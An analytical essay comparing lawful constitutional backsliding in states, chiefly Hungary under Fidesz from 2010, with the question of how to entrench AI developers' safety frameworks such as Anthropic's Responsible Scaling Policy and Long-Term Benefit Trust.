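# Legal backsliding in states and what it shows about entrenching AI developers' safety commitments

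## What entrenchment is and what legal backsliding is said to show about it

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Most national constitutions contain some form of it. A parliament can usually rewrite a tax law by simple majority, but it needs a larger majority, a referendum or the consent of some other body to rewrite the constitution. Some people who worry about advanced AI want the companies that build it to make their safety promises similarly hard to change, because the companies can now rewrite most of them on their own. Scholars of constitutional law have spent more than a decade documenting how elected governments lawfully dismantle constitutional limits. If entrenched rules fail in states, which have courts and elections to defend them, they may fail sooner in companies.

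### Forms of entrenchment

*Entrenching and Undercutting* (Perry, 2015) summarises the constitutional scholar Nick Barber's definition of entrenchment. Any law-making institution has default rules for changing the law within its jurisdiction, and an entrenching rule makes change harder than it would be under those defaults. Whether a company's rule entrenches a policy therefore depends on the company's own defaults. For example, requiring board approval for a policy change entrenches the policy only if management could otherwise have changed it alone.

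Constitutions entrench their provisions through amendment rules, the procedures for changing their text. The most common device is the supermajority vote. South Africa's National Assembly can amend most of the constitution by a two-thirds majority, but it needs three-fourths to change the founding principles, including universal adult suffrage. Supermajorities are meant to make a government bargain with its opponents, because it cannot normally reach the required figure alone, according to *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde 2017), a guide for drafters from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. A party and its allies that win two-thirds of the seats, as Fidesz and its allies did in Hungary in 2010, do not need to bargain. The difficulty of amendment also depends on whether the threshold applies to votes cast or to total membership. In a chamber of 100 where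 60 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 20 abstain, an amendment clears two-thirds of the votes cast but falls seven votes short of two-thirds of the membership.

Other constitutions require several bodies to approve an amendment. An amendment to the US Constitution ordinarily needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and then ratification by three-fourths of the states. This form of entrenchment adds what political scientists call veto players, which are people or bodies that must agree before a rule can change.

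Waiting periods slow the decision down. In the Netherlands, parliament must approve a constitutional amendment, face a general election and then approve it again, this time by a two-thirds majority in both houses.

Unamendable clauses are the strongest form of entrenchment, since no majority may change them by amendment. France protects its republican form of government this way, and Böckenförde counts more than 70 constitutions with such a clause. Drafters often write them after a dictatorship or a war. One drawback is that a clause that later proves unworkable cannot be lawfully fixed. Another is that someone, usually a court, has to decide whether an amendment violates an unamendable clause.

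Rigidity therefore has drawbacks too, and Böckenförde treats constitutional design as a balance. A constitution that is too hard to change blocks necessary reforms and loses legitimacy, but one that is too easy to change is vulnerable to the government of the day. He quotes the jurist Dieter Grimm, who warns that a constitution has lost its function once politicians can rewrite the framework in the same way as they act within it.

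Perry distinguishes legal entrenchment from conventional entrenchment, in which an unwritten practice makes a rule harder to change. A government can break such a practice without breaking any law.

### Legal backsliding

Legal backsliding is the weakening of democratic limits on power through steps that are lawful, or that the government claims are lawful, rather than through a coup. Three legal scholars have named overlapping parts of it. David Landau uses "abusive constitutionalism" to mean amending or replacing a constitution to undermine democracy. Kim Lane Scheppele's term, "autocratic legalism", is broader and describes elected leaders using their mandate and any kind of legal change, including ordinary statutes, to remove the checks on themselves. Mark Tushnet uses "constitutional hardball" for moves that stay within legal doctrine but strain the unwritten understandings behind it.

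Much of the pessimism about entrenchment comes from the first of these. In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau (2013) used Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela to argue that would-be autocrats can undermine democracy "with relative ease" by amending or replacing constitutions. He found the standard defences, such as the doctrine that lets judges strike down a constitutional amendment as itself unconstitutional, either hard to use against this threat or easy to avoid.

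His examples are cases in which the erosion went ahead. They show that lawful dismantling is possible in more than one region, but not how often it happens, because they leave out the attempts that failed and the ones that an amendment rule deterred.

### What a safety framework is and who can change it

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. It tests its models for that capability and commits to stronger security and tighter controls on use once a model has it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation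 GovAI. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites frameworks from Amazon, Microsoft and the South Korean company NAVER.

Anthropic's safety framework, which sets out what the company itself will do, is separate from the document Anthropic calls a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes the constitution as a 79-page text, published in January 2026, on how Claude should behave and why.

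The developer writes the framework, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and can amend the text. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026 and describes the policy as a living document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, was the ninth version and the fifth in 2026. Anthropic logs the changes publicly, and some add oversight. For example, Version 3.2 gave an internal governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, authority to request external review of the company's risk reports.

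The company has just as much discretion in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A developer that wanted to lighten its obligations could sometimes do so by judging that a threshold had not been crossed, without amending its commitments.

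*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares AI governance arrangements, rates frontier developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample. Developers can revise them unilaterally and do not have to justify safety decisions before any forum. A statute requiring a developer to follow its own framework would be more binding, because the developer could not repeal the statute. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he lists principles for AI legislation separately from the voluntary actions his company has taken towards them.

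### Why people look to constitutions

The case for binding AI developers to their safety commitments starts from market pressure. If one developer weakens its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, adds that traditional for-profit corporations seem ill-suited to restrain themselves where safety and profit conflict. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, cites the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predict an "amoral drift" in which market pressure and lax legal constraints gradually destroy a company's social mission. This can happen without bad faith, since managers who sincerely made a commitment may find it expensive three years later, and their successors never made it.

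*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, turns this worry into a constitutional argument. It compares Claude's constitution, which Anthropic writes, interprets, enforces and can rewrite, to the tolerance of Frederick the Great of Prussia, which did not bind his successors because no structure preserved it. It contrasts both with England after 1688, where the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change taxes or the terms of its loans, and the main parties had reasons to keep to the bargain. The essay's complaint about Claude's constitution also applies to a safety framework. The essay calls for enforcement by outsiders and for amendment procedures that the company does not control alone. A modest first step would be an external board of five to seven members, possibly with authority to delay any deployment by 90 days pending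 independent review, which would make the board a new veto player in constitutional terms.

Anthropic already uses entrenchment in its corporate structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees and the stockholders can alter it together. So can the trustees and the directors, until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can also alter it without the trustees, and the required supermajority grows over time. These rules entrench the Trust's own powers in the full sense, but they don't protect the wording of the safety framework.

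The Trust may also be weaker than the early design suggests. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the company's application to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust.

There is a respectable case against entrenchment. Anthropic, which calls its policy a "voluntary framework" (2026), argues that risk governance in a fast-moving field should be iterative, and a threshold drafted in 2023 may measure the wrong thing by 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a policy that its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had presented as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In its analysis of the rewrite, GovAI thought it better on balance for a company to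 be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice, but feared that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Constitution drafters face the same trade-off between making provisions hard to change and leaving room to fix them.

### The argument from states to companies

The sceptical argument about entrenching safety commitments can be written in four steps:

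1. States entrench important commitments, and courts, elections and political opposition stand behind the entrenched text.
2. Elected governments have nonetheless undone such commitments by lawful means.
3. AI developers have fewer of these supports.
4. Therefore entrenchment will protect a safety commitment in a company less than it protects a constitutional commitment in a state.

The conclusion is comparative, so entrenchment could still do some good in a company. Anyone who claims it is useless there needs a further argument.

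The premises are in slight tension. If companies are worse off because they lack courts, elections and opposition, then those supports must have blocked or slowed some attempts to undo commitments in states. If governments instead undid entrenched commitments so easily that the supports made no difference, a company would lose nothing by lacking them, and entrenchment would be about equally weak in both settings. The argument holds only if the evidence on states shows that the supports help, but often not enough.

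AI developers' safety commitments have fewer supports, but they do have some. The Long-Term Benefit Trust falls under Delaware law, and Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the agreement behind it, as can stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Employees and investors can also act as veto players. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, employees and Microsoft, a major investor and supplier, brought about his return. But in doing so they overrode the board, which was supposed to guard the company's mission.

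The four steps also leave out how strong the pressure to change a text is. A president who wants to stay in office for life has different motives and tools from a company that wants to release a product before its rival. The comparison holds only if the pressure on laws and on safety commitments is roughly similar, or if the argument allows for the difference.

### Three meanings of "entrenchment failed"

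The phrase "entrenchment failed" can describe three outcomes, and they call for different evidence.

The simplest case is *lawful change*, in which people with the power to amend the text change it by following its amendment rule, as Hungary's government did with its two-thirds majority. The rule worked as written, but its requirements were too easy for them to meet. For a company policy, "lawful" has to mean that the company followed its own procedure and broke no outside law.

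In a *bypass*, the text stays the same but no longer constrains anyone. *Why Entrench Formal Amendment Rules* gives the examples of Chad and the Central African Republic, whose constitutions make fundamental rights unamendable largely for public relations. Counting amendments would miss this problem and make the clauses look secure.

The two can occur together, even on a very small scale. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, a lapse it judged to pose minimal risk. The new version of the policy set the interval at six months. An observer would need to check compliance to find the late evaluation and also compare the two versions to see that the deadline had moved.

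The remaining outcome is *delay*, where the change went through, but later and with more difficulty than it would have without the entrenching rule. This outcome is the hardest to score, because a rule that holds off a government for two years has failed as a barrier but may have lasted until another election. The value of a delay depends on who can use the time. A company has no voters, so it would have to be employees, stockholders, journalists or regulators. The value also depends on how quickly the rules change. Anthropic brought each of the four versions that followed its February 2026 rewrite into force within 45 days of the one before, so a 90-day wait on amendments would have been longer than any of those gaps.

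## Theory: how an entrenched rule can be defeated by lawful means

Suppose a constitution says that an independent commission runs national elections, and that parliament can change this clause only by a two-thirds vote. A government that wants to control the commission has at least six routes, each of them lawful or close enough that its lawyers can defend it:

1. It can amend the clause, if it can find two-thirds of the votes.
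2. It can change the amendment rule first, lowering the two-thirds requirement, and then amend the clause under the easier procedure.
3. It can replace the whole constitution with one that does not mention the commission.
4. It can pack the court that interprets the clause, for example by adding seats and filling them with supporters.
5. It can obtain a new interpretation, in which a court rules that a commission appointed by the prime minister still counts as independent.
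6. It can break an unwritten norm that the clause depends on. If the text does not say who sits on the commission, and the parties have always shared the seats, the government can take them all.

Governments often combine these routes. Turkey's government, for example, amended the constitution partly to pack the Constitutional Court, according to *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020).

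### Changing the text

The most obvious way to defeat an entrenched rule is to amend it. Requiring a referendum as well as a parliamentary vote protects the rule only if voters are likely to reject the change. In April 2017 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, won a referendum by 51 percent to 49 on constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave all executive power to the president.

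Some constitutions, such as South Africa's, make their most important parts harder to amend, an approach that Dixon and Landau defend in *Tiered Constitutional Design*. But someone has to decide which tier of rules applies to a proposed change. Ecuador has three tiers, and in 2014 its Constitutional Court, which supporters of President Rafael Correa dominated, chose the easiest one for abolishing presidential term limits. Landau (2020), in *Formalism and Democracy in the Design of Amendment Rules*, calls Ecuador's design "state-of-the-art" but credits street protests, not the design, with ending Correa's effort to stay in power.

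Changing the amendment rule first works when that rule is easier to change than the clauses it protects. Suppose the election commission clause needs a four-fifths vote, but two-thirds of parliament can change the article that sets this requirement. A government with two-thirds of the seats can remove the requirement in one vote and change the clause in a second, so the extra protection only causes a short delay. Hungary's government removed a four-fifths requirement by a two-thirds vote in 2010. Drafters can close this gap by making the amendment rule subject to its own highest threshold, as South Africa's constitution does. This is easy to do and there is little excuse for leaving it out, although it doesn't block the remaining routes.

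Replacing a constitution avoids its amendment rule. Constitutional theorists have often treated a new constitution as an act of the people themselves, which the old constitution has no authority to regulate. Hugo Chávez, elected president of Venezuela in 1998, used this idea when his new party had little control over the other branches of government. He summoned a constituent assembly, an elected body that writes a new constitution, and designed the election rules so that his side took 95 percent of the seats with 60 percent of the vote. The new constitution strengthened the presidency and abolished the senate.

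Amendment and replacement are partial substitutes, so restricting one can increase the use of the other. Landau and Dixon (2015), in *Constraining Constitutional Change*, warn that restrictions on amendment may give politicians more reason to replace the constitution if nothing restricts replacement. Michael Coenen, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, considered this perhaps its most important lesson. A constitution that is very hard to amend could in principle be less secure than one that is moderately hard to amend, because replacement puts every clause at risk, while an amendment may change only one.

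### Changing what the text means

A government that cannot change a rule's text can try to change who interprets it. Poland's ruling party after 2015 lacked the votes to amend the constitution, so it worked through the judiciary and ordinary statutes instead. Court packing does not defeat the protected rule directly, but it makes a favourable interpretation much easier to get. It also removes the body that might have struck down an improper amendment, which makes several other ways of defeating the rule easier.

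Landau and Dixon argue that courts, usually seen as a constitution's last defence, can also be used against it. They define abusive judicial review as constitutional interpretation by judges that intentionally attacks the minimum core of electoral democracy. In the weak form, a court upholds actions the government has already taken, lending them legitimacy. In the strong form, the court itself attacks that core, as when Venezuela's Supreme Court nullified the powers of the national legislature after the opposition won control of it in 2015. Landau and Dixon also cite courts that banned opposition parties or abolished presidential term limits.

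A government that already controls a court could often act without it, but a ruling may weaken the reaction from domestic and foreign opponents. People associate judicial review with the rule of law, so they may not recognise an antidemocratic measure when it comes from judges. Judges make bad decisions about elections in healthy democracies too, and without the definition's intent requirement, honest mistakes would count as abuse. But the requirement means that an observer has to establish what the judges were trying to do, usually without direct evidence.

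### Landau's pessimism and the objections to it

Landau was pessimistic about the existing defences in 2013, largely because the routes are so varied. He considered militant democracy, the German idea that a democracy may restrict parties that seek to destroy it. This is much harder to use against a party that keeps holding elections and says it is cleaning up a corrupt system than against one that openly rejects elections.

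The other prominent defence is the doctrine that lets judges strike down constitutional amendments. It fails if the government has packed the court, and it may not apply to a replacement constitution. It also weakens democratic control over the courts. As Landau notes in *Should the Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments Doctrine Be Part of the Canon*, amendment is the last resort against an overactive judiciary, and a court that can veto amendments takes that last resort away.

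Still, the doctrine has worked in Colombia. President Álvaro Uribe had already amended the constitution to allow himself a second consecutive term. The Constitutional Court then used a version of the doctrine that judges had developed themselves to block a possible bid for a third. The amendment rule alone would not have stopped him. Landau thinks the ruling plausibly helped to prevent an erosion of democracy, a more hopeful position than that of the 2013 article.

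Landau and Dixon suggest that courts enforce such limits best when they are fairly strong and independent, and when political parties or civil society are strong enough to get their rulings carried out. Success also depends on how powerful and popular the people pushing the change are. Landau and Dixon call the conditions for limiting replacement "demanding but not impossible to meet". They do not expect a court to stop a determined majority for good, but abusive replacements tend to happen in periods of political turmoil, so a legal limit can act as a "speed bump" that gives the opposition time to organise. A limit written in advance is clearer and has more popular legitimacy, while one that judges develop afterwards adapts better to unforeseen circumstances.

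Joshua Braver, a legal scholar, accepts Landau's account of the problem but argues in *Putting "Abusive Constitutionalism" and Populism in Perspective* (2018) that Landau's remedies are unworkable and needlessly conservative. His evidence comes from the Andes, where legislatures had tried and failed to overhaul the constitution by amendment, once in Bolivia, twice in Venezuela and five times in Colombia. Many citizens saw the legislatures as the problem, and the existing constitutions made no provision for a constituent assembly. He thinks the only workable solution was to call one illegally.

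Braver's deeper complaint is that Landau is biased toward the status quo because he treats constitution-making as mainly a way to preserve a stable order. In Bolivia that order had kept indigenous people and workers in poverty and stigma for centuries, and Braver thinks changing it justified the disorder. He also points out that while the assemblies in Venezuela and Ecuador concentrated power in the president, Bolivia and Colombia ended up with constitutions that check and divide power reasonably well by the region's standards.

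Landau partly answers this in later writing, where he says that stability is only a conditional good and that strictly following an authoritarian constitution's amendment rules may prolong the regime. He and Dixon also accept that courts may have no right to obstruct a genuine act of the people. But they argue that leaders can manipulate a replacement process just as they can manipulate an amendment, so a court may ask whether a leader who claims to speak for the people really does. Braver's own tally supports them, because a method that produced two balanced constitutions and two that concentrated power seems worth regulating.

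But the reply does not fully answer Braver. Landau's concession covers countries that start out authoritarian, but Bolivia before its new constitution had an elected government that presided over deep injustice. A rule that slows the next Chávez would also have slowed the Bolivian reformers. I don't think any amendment rule can avoid this, since a voting threshold applies whatever the reformers' motives. Braver is right that entrenchment does some harm even when it works, but that doesn't show that the harm usually outweighs the benefit.

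### The script that legalistic autocrats share

Scheppele starts from the leaders who use the tools of constitutional change, which are Landau's starting point. In 2018 she took the term "autocratic legalism" from Javier Corrales's work on Venezuela under Chávez and applied it more widely, as she recounts in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* (2023). The process usually begins when voters lose patience with the established parties. A leader wins an election by promising to sweep away the old system, then treats the victory as permission to remove whatever stands in the way.

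The leader often targets the constitutional court early, because it could strike down later changes. Loyalists take over the court and other supervisory bodies, such as the prosecutor's office and the election commission, sometimes with terms long enough to outlast the government. New election rules then make the leader harder to defeat. Some opposition parties and newspapers survive, which helps the leader deny being an autocrat. Critics are more likely to lose a job or an advertising contract than to go to prison. The order and speed vary. Scheppele notes that Chávez and Correa replaced their constitutions soon after taking office, while Erdoğan governed for years before his plans became clear.

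Each step can look innocent because leaders borrow it from a working democracy. Scheppele's best example combines two countries' election rules. American politicians draw district boundaries to favour their own party, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany lets district populations differ from the average by up to 15 percent, but it distributes party-list seats so that the final result matches the national vote. A government can rig an election by combining American boundary-drawing with German variation in district size and leaving out both countries' safeguards.

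Enlarging a court is similarly ambiguous. Erdoğan's government added judges to Turkey's Constitutional Court while giving it many more cases, and Hungary's government did the same a year later. More cases require more judges, so critics could not easily tell whether each government was capturing its court or supporting it.

In 2023 Scheppele wrote that her earlier account may have focused too much on formal legal change. Leaders can often exploit weaknesses in the laws they inherit, and controlling the people who interpret and apply those laws may matter more than writing new ones. Leaders can also let an institution fail by withholding staff, money or enforcement, which she and the legal scholar David Pozen call "executive underreach". In the election commission example, the government would leave the clause unchanged but stop paying for enough staff to run an election. Underreach belongs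 with the six routes, although it involves no legal step that a court could strike down.

### Telling erosion from reform

If every step has an innocent version, examining steps one at a time will not distinguish erosion from reform. Nor will identifying which legal tool was used. *Toward Restorative Constitutionalism?* observes that the tools of abusive change can also reverse it, citing India, where the Janata Party used constitutional amendments in 1977 to undo some of the abusive changes made before it took office.

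Scheppele looks instead at the direction of the whole programme. Her early warning sign is a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions that check a leader or the rules that hold the leader to account. The underlying question is whether voters will still be able to remove the government once they tire of it. Elections are not much use for this without independent media, neutral officials and parties that can compete. She thinks leaders may still change the basic constraints on their power, but only with lasting supermajority support and respect for those who disagree.

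Dixon and Landau define a minimum core of democracy, which consists of competitive elections, the political rights that go with them and basic checks on those in power. Levinson (2021), in *Assessing "Abusive Constitutionalism" in a Complex Political Universe*, calls this definition "quite minimalist". He compares the temptation to do without a definition to Justice Potter Stewart's remark that he knew pornography when he saw it. A narrow definition makes it harder to label every disliked reform as abuse, but it will also miss changes that make a country less free without threatening elections.

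Neither test works well early on. A pattern becomes clear only after several steps, and by then the government may control the institutions that could have responded. Evidence of intent also builds up over those steps, so it may come too late as well. Acting on the first step avoids that danger but will sometimes block a government that really is fixing a corrupt or overloaded court. When a government borrows a rule from another country, an observer can reduce the problem by checking, before the rule takes effect, whether the government also borrowed the safeguard that accompanied it there.

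### Hardball and the norms that fill gaps in the text

A text never covers everything, and unwritten norms fill many of the gaps. Tushnet (2004), in *Constitutional Hardball*, describes what happens when politicians stop observing them. His definition has three parts:

1. Standard constitutional doctrine can justify the move, if sometimes only barely.
2. The move is inconsistent with settled understandings that come before the constitutional text, in the sense that the system takes them for granted.
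3. The stakes are extremely high, because control of the national government as a whole is in play.

Tushnet thinks hardball occurs when politicians see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently. His examples include the impeachment of President Clinton and the 2003 decision by Republicans in Texas and Colorado to redraw congressional districts mid-decade. Because such moves are usually legal, the losing side has few grounds to challenge them in court.

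The defeat of the 1937 court-packing plan shows that a norm can hold where the constitutional text leaves a gap. The US Constitution does not say how many justices sit on the Supreme Court. Congress sets the number by statute, and had changed it several times before settling on nine in 1869. The Court had struck down important parts of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and in February 1937 he asked Congress for power to appoint an extra justice for each one over 70 who did not retire, up to a maximum of six. He initially presented this as help for an ageing and overworked court, much as later governments would present their own court changes. His party held more than three-quarters of the seats in each chamber, so he needed no opposition votes. Yet the Democratic-controlled Senate Judiciary Committee condemned the bill, and in July the Senate sent it back to committee. It never passed.

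Respect for the Court's independence was probably part of the reason the bill failed, but its effect can't be separated from that of other events. During the spring the Court began to uphold laws of the kind it had been striking down, and one of the justices most hostile to the New Deal announced his retirement. Senators therefore had less to gain from the bill by July than in February. The norm against packing the Court may also have been weaker before 1937 than after it, since later presidents learned from the defeat how much political damage an attempt would do. Landau and Dixon believe that informal norms remain the main barrier to capture of the US courts, because the formal rules do not make capture especially difficult, and they see signs that the norms are weakening.

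Norms can erode quickly because each breach gives the other side an excuse for its own. In 2016 Senate Republicans refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. The following year Democrats filibustered Neil Gorsuch, President Trump's nominee for the same seat. Ending a filibuster took more than a simple majority, so Republicans changed the Senate's rules to let a simple majority confirm a justice. They could point out that Democrats had done the same for lower-court nominees in 2013. None of these moves required a change to the Constitution.

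Both US parties play constitutional hardball, but Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, claim that Republicans have done so more often and more intensely since the mid-1990s. They find a clear gap in fights over the debt ceiling and restrictions on voting, and a much smaller one in Senate obstruction of appeals court nominees. Their claim is hard to test by counting, because someone must first decide what the norm was and how far each move departed from it. Fishkin and Pozen admit that their own politics may affect those judgements, and their argument is qualitative, so it is best read as an informed judgement about one country over about 25 years. Even if they are wrong about the parties, a norm that depends on mutual restraint gives little protection once one side stops expecting restraint from the other.

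### The cheapest route

The number of routes matters because a government can choose among them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that controlling the election commission is worth 60 points to the government, and that each route takes votes, money and time and causes public anger. Parliament then considers a reform that would make the clause much harder to amend.

| Route | Cost before the reform | Cost after the reform |
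|---|---|---|
| Amend the clause | 20 | 80 |
| Get a new interpretation from the existing court | 35 | 35 |
| Pack the court, then get the interpretation | 65 | 65 |
| Replace the constitution | 90 | 90 |

Before the reform, the government amends the clause at a cost of 20. Afterwards it goes to court and pays 35. The reform raised the cost of amendment by 60 points, but the government's cheapest route became only 15 points more expensive. Everything above 35 was wasted, because raising the cost of amendment above the cost of reinterpretation adds no protection. In general, the protection a rule enjoys equals the lowest cost among all the routes around it:

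protection = min(cost of route 1, cost of route 2, …, cost of route n)

The government goes ahead if its gain is larger than this minimum. The 15 points would still stop a government that valued control of the commission at only 30. To stop one that values it at 60, the drafters would also have to raise reinterpretation above 60 points, perhaps by giving judges more secure terms. If they raised it above 65, packing the court would become the route with the fewest points, but at 65 it would still exceed the government's gain.

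The routes will often differ in how much they give the government, but the example assumes they all give the same. A court can stretch the word "independent", but some readings are too implausible even for friendly judges. If a ruling delivered only 40 of the 60 points, and going to court still used up 35, the government would gain 5 points that way. Amendment would remain more attractive until it used up 55 points, so making it harder would keep adding protection well beyond 35. Whether extra entrenchment is wasted therefore depends on how good a substitute reinterpretation is for amendment.

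This account also leaves out how visible each route is. An amendment forces a public vote on a specific text, whereas few people follow a ruling on appointment procedures. Making amendment harder might push a government towards a route that its opponents notice too late. It could also help the opponents, if the remaining routes are easy to see and the public is paying attention. One could include public anger in the numbers, as the example does, but they would then depend on journalists and voters as much as on the constitution.

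The table also treats the difficulty of each route as fixed and independent of the others. In practice one step can make the next easier, which is a good reason for a government to start with the court even when packing it is hard. The routes also differ in how long their results last, since a later court can abandon an interpretation but a later government may struggle to reverse an entrenched amendment. Finally, the model includes only one government with one bad aim, so it leaves out the useful reforms that greater difficulty would also prevent.

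### How far theory can go

Theory can show, without a case study, that a particular protection has a gap. For example, a four-fifths requirement that two-thirds of parliament can repeal is weak against a government with two-thirds of the seats. Theory also gives a reason to distrust a fall in the number of amendments as evidence that a reform worked, because the same changes may have been made through the courts.

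The model cannot show how often governments switch routes, or how difficult the routes are to use in a real country. Those questions need evidence, but the model indicates what to look for. If other routes are perfect substitutes and easy to use, harder amendment rules should reduce formal amendments without reducing constitutional change overall. If the substitutes are poor, total change should fall too.

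Having a legal route to lasting power also does not guarantee that a leader will reach it. Scheppele's 2023 essay discusses leaders in Brazil, South Africa, India, Hungary and the United States whom she considers aspiring autocrats. By then, all except those in Hungary and India had lost power, though Trump has since returned to office. Scholars chose these five countries because they had a problem, so the cases cannot be used to estimate a general success rate.

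## Case study: Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary is a standard example of legal backsliding. Between 2010 and 2013 the party Fidesz, led by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, replaced the constitution and took control of most of the bodies that could check the party's power, largely by following the constitution's amendment rule. In 2026 a new party, Tisza, won enough seats to replace Fidesz's constitution in the same way.

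### A constitution that one vote could change

Hungary's old constitution dated from 1949, but the politicians who negotiated the end of communist rule rewrote nearly all of it in 1989 and 1990. Parliament had a single chamber of 386 members, and two-thirds of them could amend the constitution without a referendum, a waiting period or a second vote after an election. No clause was unamendable, so any 258 members could change anything in the text, including the amendment rule, in one vote.

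The rule counted seats, and Hungary's electoral system gave the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes. In 2010 Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democrats, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. Fidesz won 173 of the 176 districts that each elected one member. Party lists filled the other seats, partly to compensate the losing parties, but there were too few list seats to offset Fidesz's district wins. Fidesz and its ally won 263 seats in total, five more than they needed to amend the constitution without other parties' votes.

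This was not a freak result. The winner has reached two-thirds in every election since.

| Election | Winner | Share of the vote | Seats won | Seats needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz and ally | 53% | 263 of 386 | 258 |
| 2014 | Fidesz and ally | 45% | 133 of 199 | 133 |
| 2018 | Fidesz and ally | 49% | 133 of 199 | 133 |
| 2022 | Fidesz and ally | 54% | 135 of 199 | 133 |
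| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 141 of 199 | 133 |

A party with about half the vote could therefore usually amend the constitution without other parties' support, and in 2014 Fidesz won enough seats to do so with less than half the vote.

### The four-fifths rule

Hungarian politicians had noticed the danger before 2010. After the 1994 election, a coalition of Socialists and liberals held 72 percent of the seats and wanted to write a new constitution. To reassure the opposition that the coalition would not write it alone, parliament amended the existing constitution in 1995 to require a four-fifths vote, or 309 of 386 members, on the rules for preparing a new one. The drafting later collapsed, but the requirement stayed in the constitution.

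Parliament could repeal the 1995 amendment's four-fifths requirement by a two-thirds vote, like any other part of the constitution, because the amendment did not require four-fifths to repeal it. In July 2010 Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to delete the requirement, which removed that obstacle to a new constitution.

If the requirement had also covered its own repeal, Fidesz would have been 46 votes short and would have needed a deal with either the Socialists, who had 59 seats, or the far-right party Jobbik, which had 47. This would have constrained Fidesz, although a deal with Jobbik would have done little to reassure the people the rule was meant to protect.

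Even then, the rule would have covered only the preparation of a new constitution. Fidesz could have reached much the same result by amending the old one article by article. To prevent that, the drafters would also have had to raise the threshold for amending the articles on the most important institutions.

### From the first amendments to the Fourth Amendment

Fidesz amended the old constitution about a dozen times in its first year, before a new one replaced it. Several of the changes affected the Constitutional Court, which had 11 judges and could strike down laws. Until 2010 a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated the judges, so a government needed some support from other parties. Fidesz made the committee's membership proportional to each party's seats, which let it nominate and elect judges alone. When the Court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on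 severance pay in autumn 2010, parliament removed most tax and budget laws from its jurisdiction. In 2011 parliament enlarged the Court to 15 judges.

Parliament adopted the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011, about five weeks after receiving the draft. It passed by 262 votes to 44, with support only from Fidesz and its ally. There was no referendum. The Fundamental Law took effect on 1 January 2012 and, like the previous constitution, could be amended by a two-thirds vote of a single chamber.

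Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Senior judges held most of the leadership positions, so the change opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The Constitutional Court annulled the change in July 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary that November, but by then the government had replaced many of the judges. Parliament had also ended Chief Justice András Baka's term early after he criticised its plans for the courts. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled his removal unlawful.

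The government took three years to capture the Constitutional Court. It enlarged the Court but did not immediately gain a loyal majority, because judges elected before 2010 stayed until their terms ended. In November 2012 the Court struck down a law that punished homeless people for living in public spaces, and in January 2013 it struck down a plan to make voters register before elections.

In March 2013 parliament responded with the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law, which wrote into the constitution several measures that the Court had rejected, including permission to penalise people for living in public spaces. The amendment also repealed the Court's rulings from before 2012 and limited its review of constitutional amendments to whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. Fidesz's appointees gained a majority on the Court that year.

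The Court could only delay the government. It ruled against important laws for almost three years, but each time the government had the votes to respond with a constitutional amendment. The delay would have mattered more if it had lasted until the next election, in 2014, but by then Fidesz had captured the Court and rewritten the electoral law.

### Entrenchment against the next government

Fidesz used entrenchment too. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele observed in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (July 2012) that the new constitution left the government with very few checks while letting it place loyalists in long-term posts, where they could veto the plans of future governments. These aims were compatible because Fidesz could change almost any rule as long as it held two-thirds of the seats, but a successor with an ordinary majority could not.

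Much of this protection came from cardinal laws, which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. Hungary had such laws before 2010, but Fidesz greatly expanded their scope. The Fundamental Law came to require them in about 35 areas, according to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026). Some covered constitutional matters, but others covered family policy and taxation, which voters in most democracies expect a new government to be able to change.

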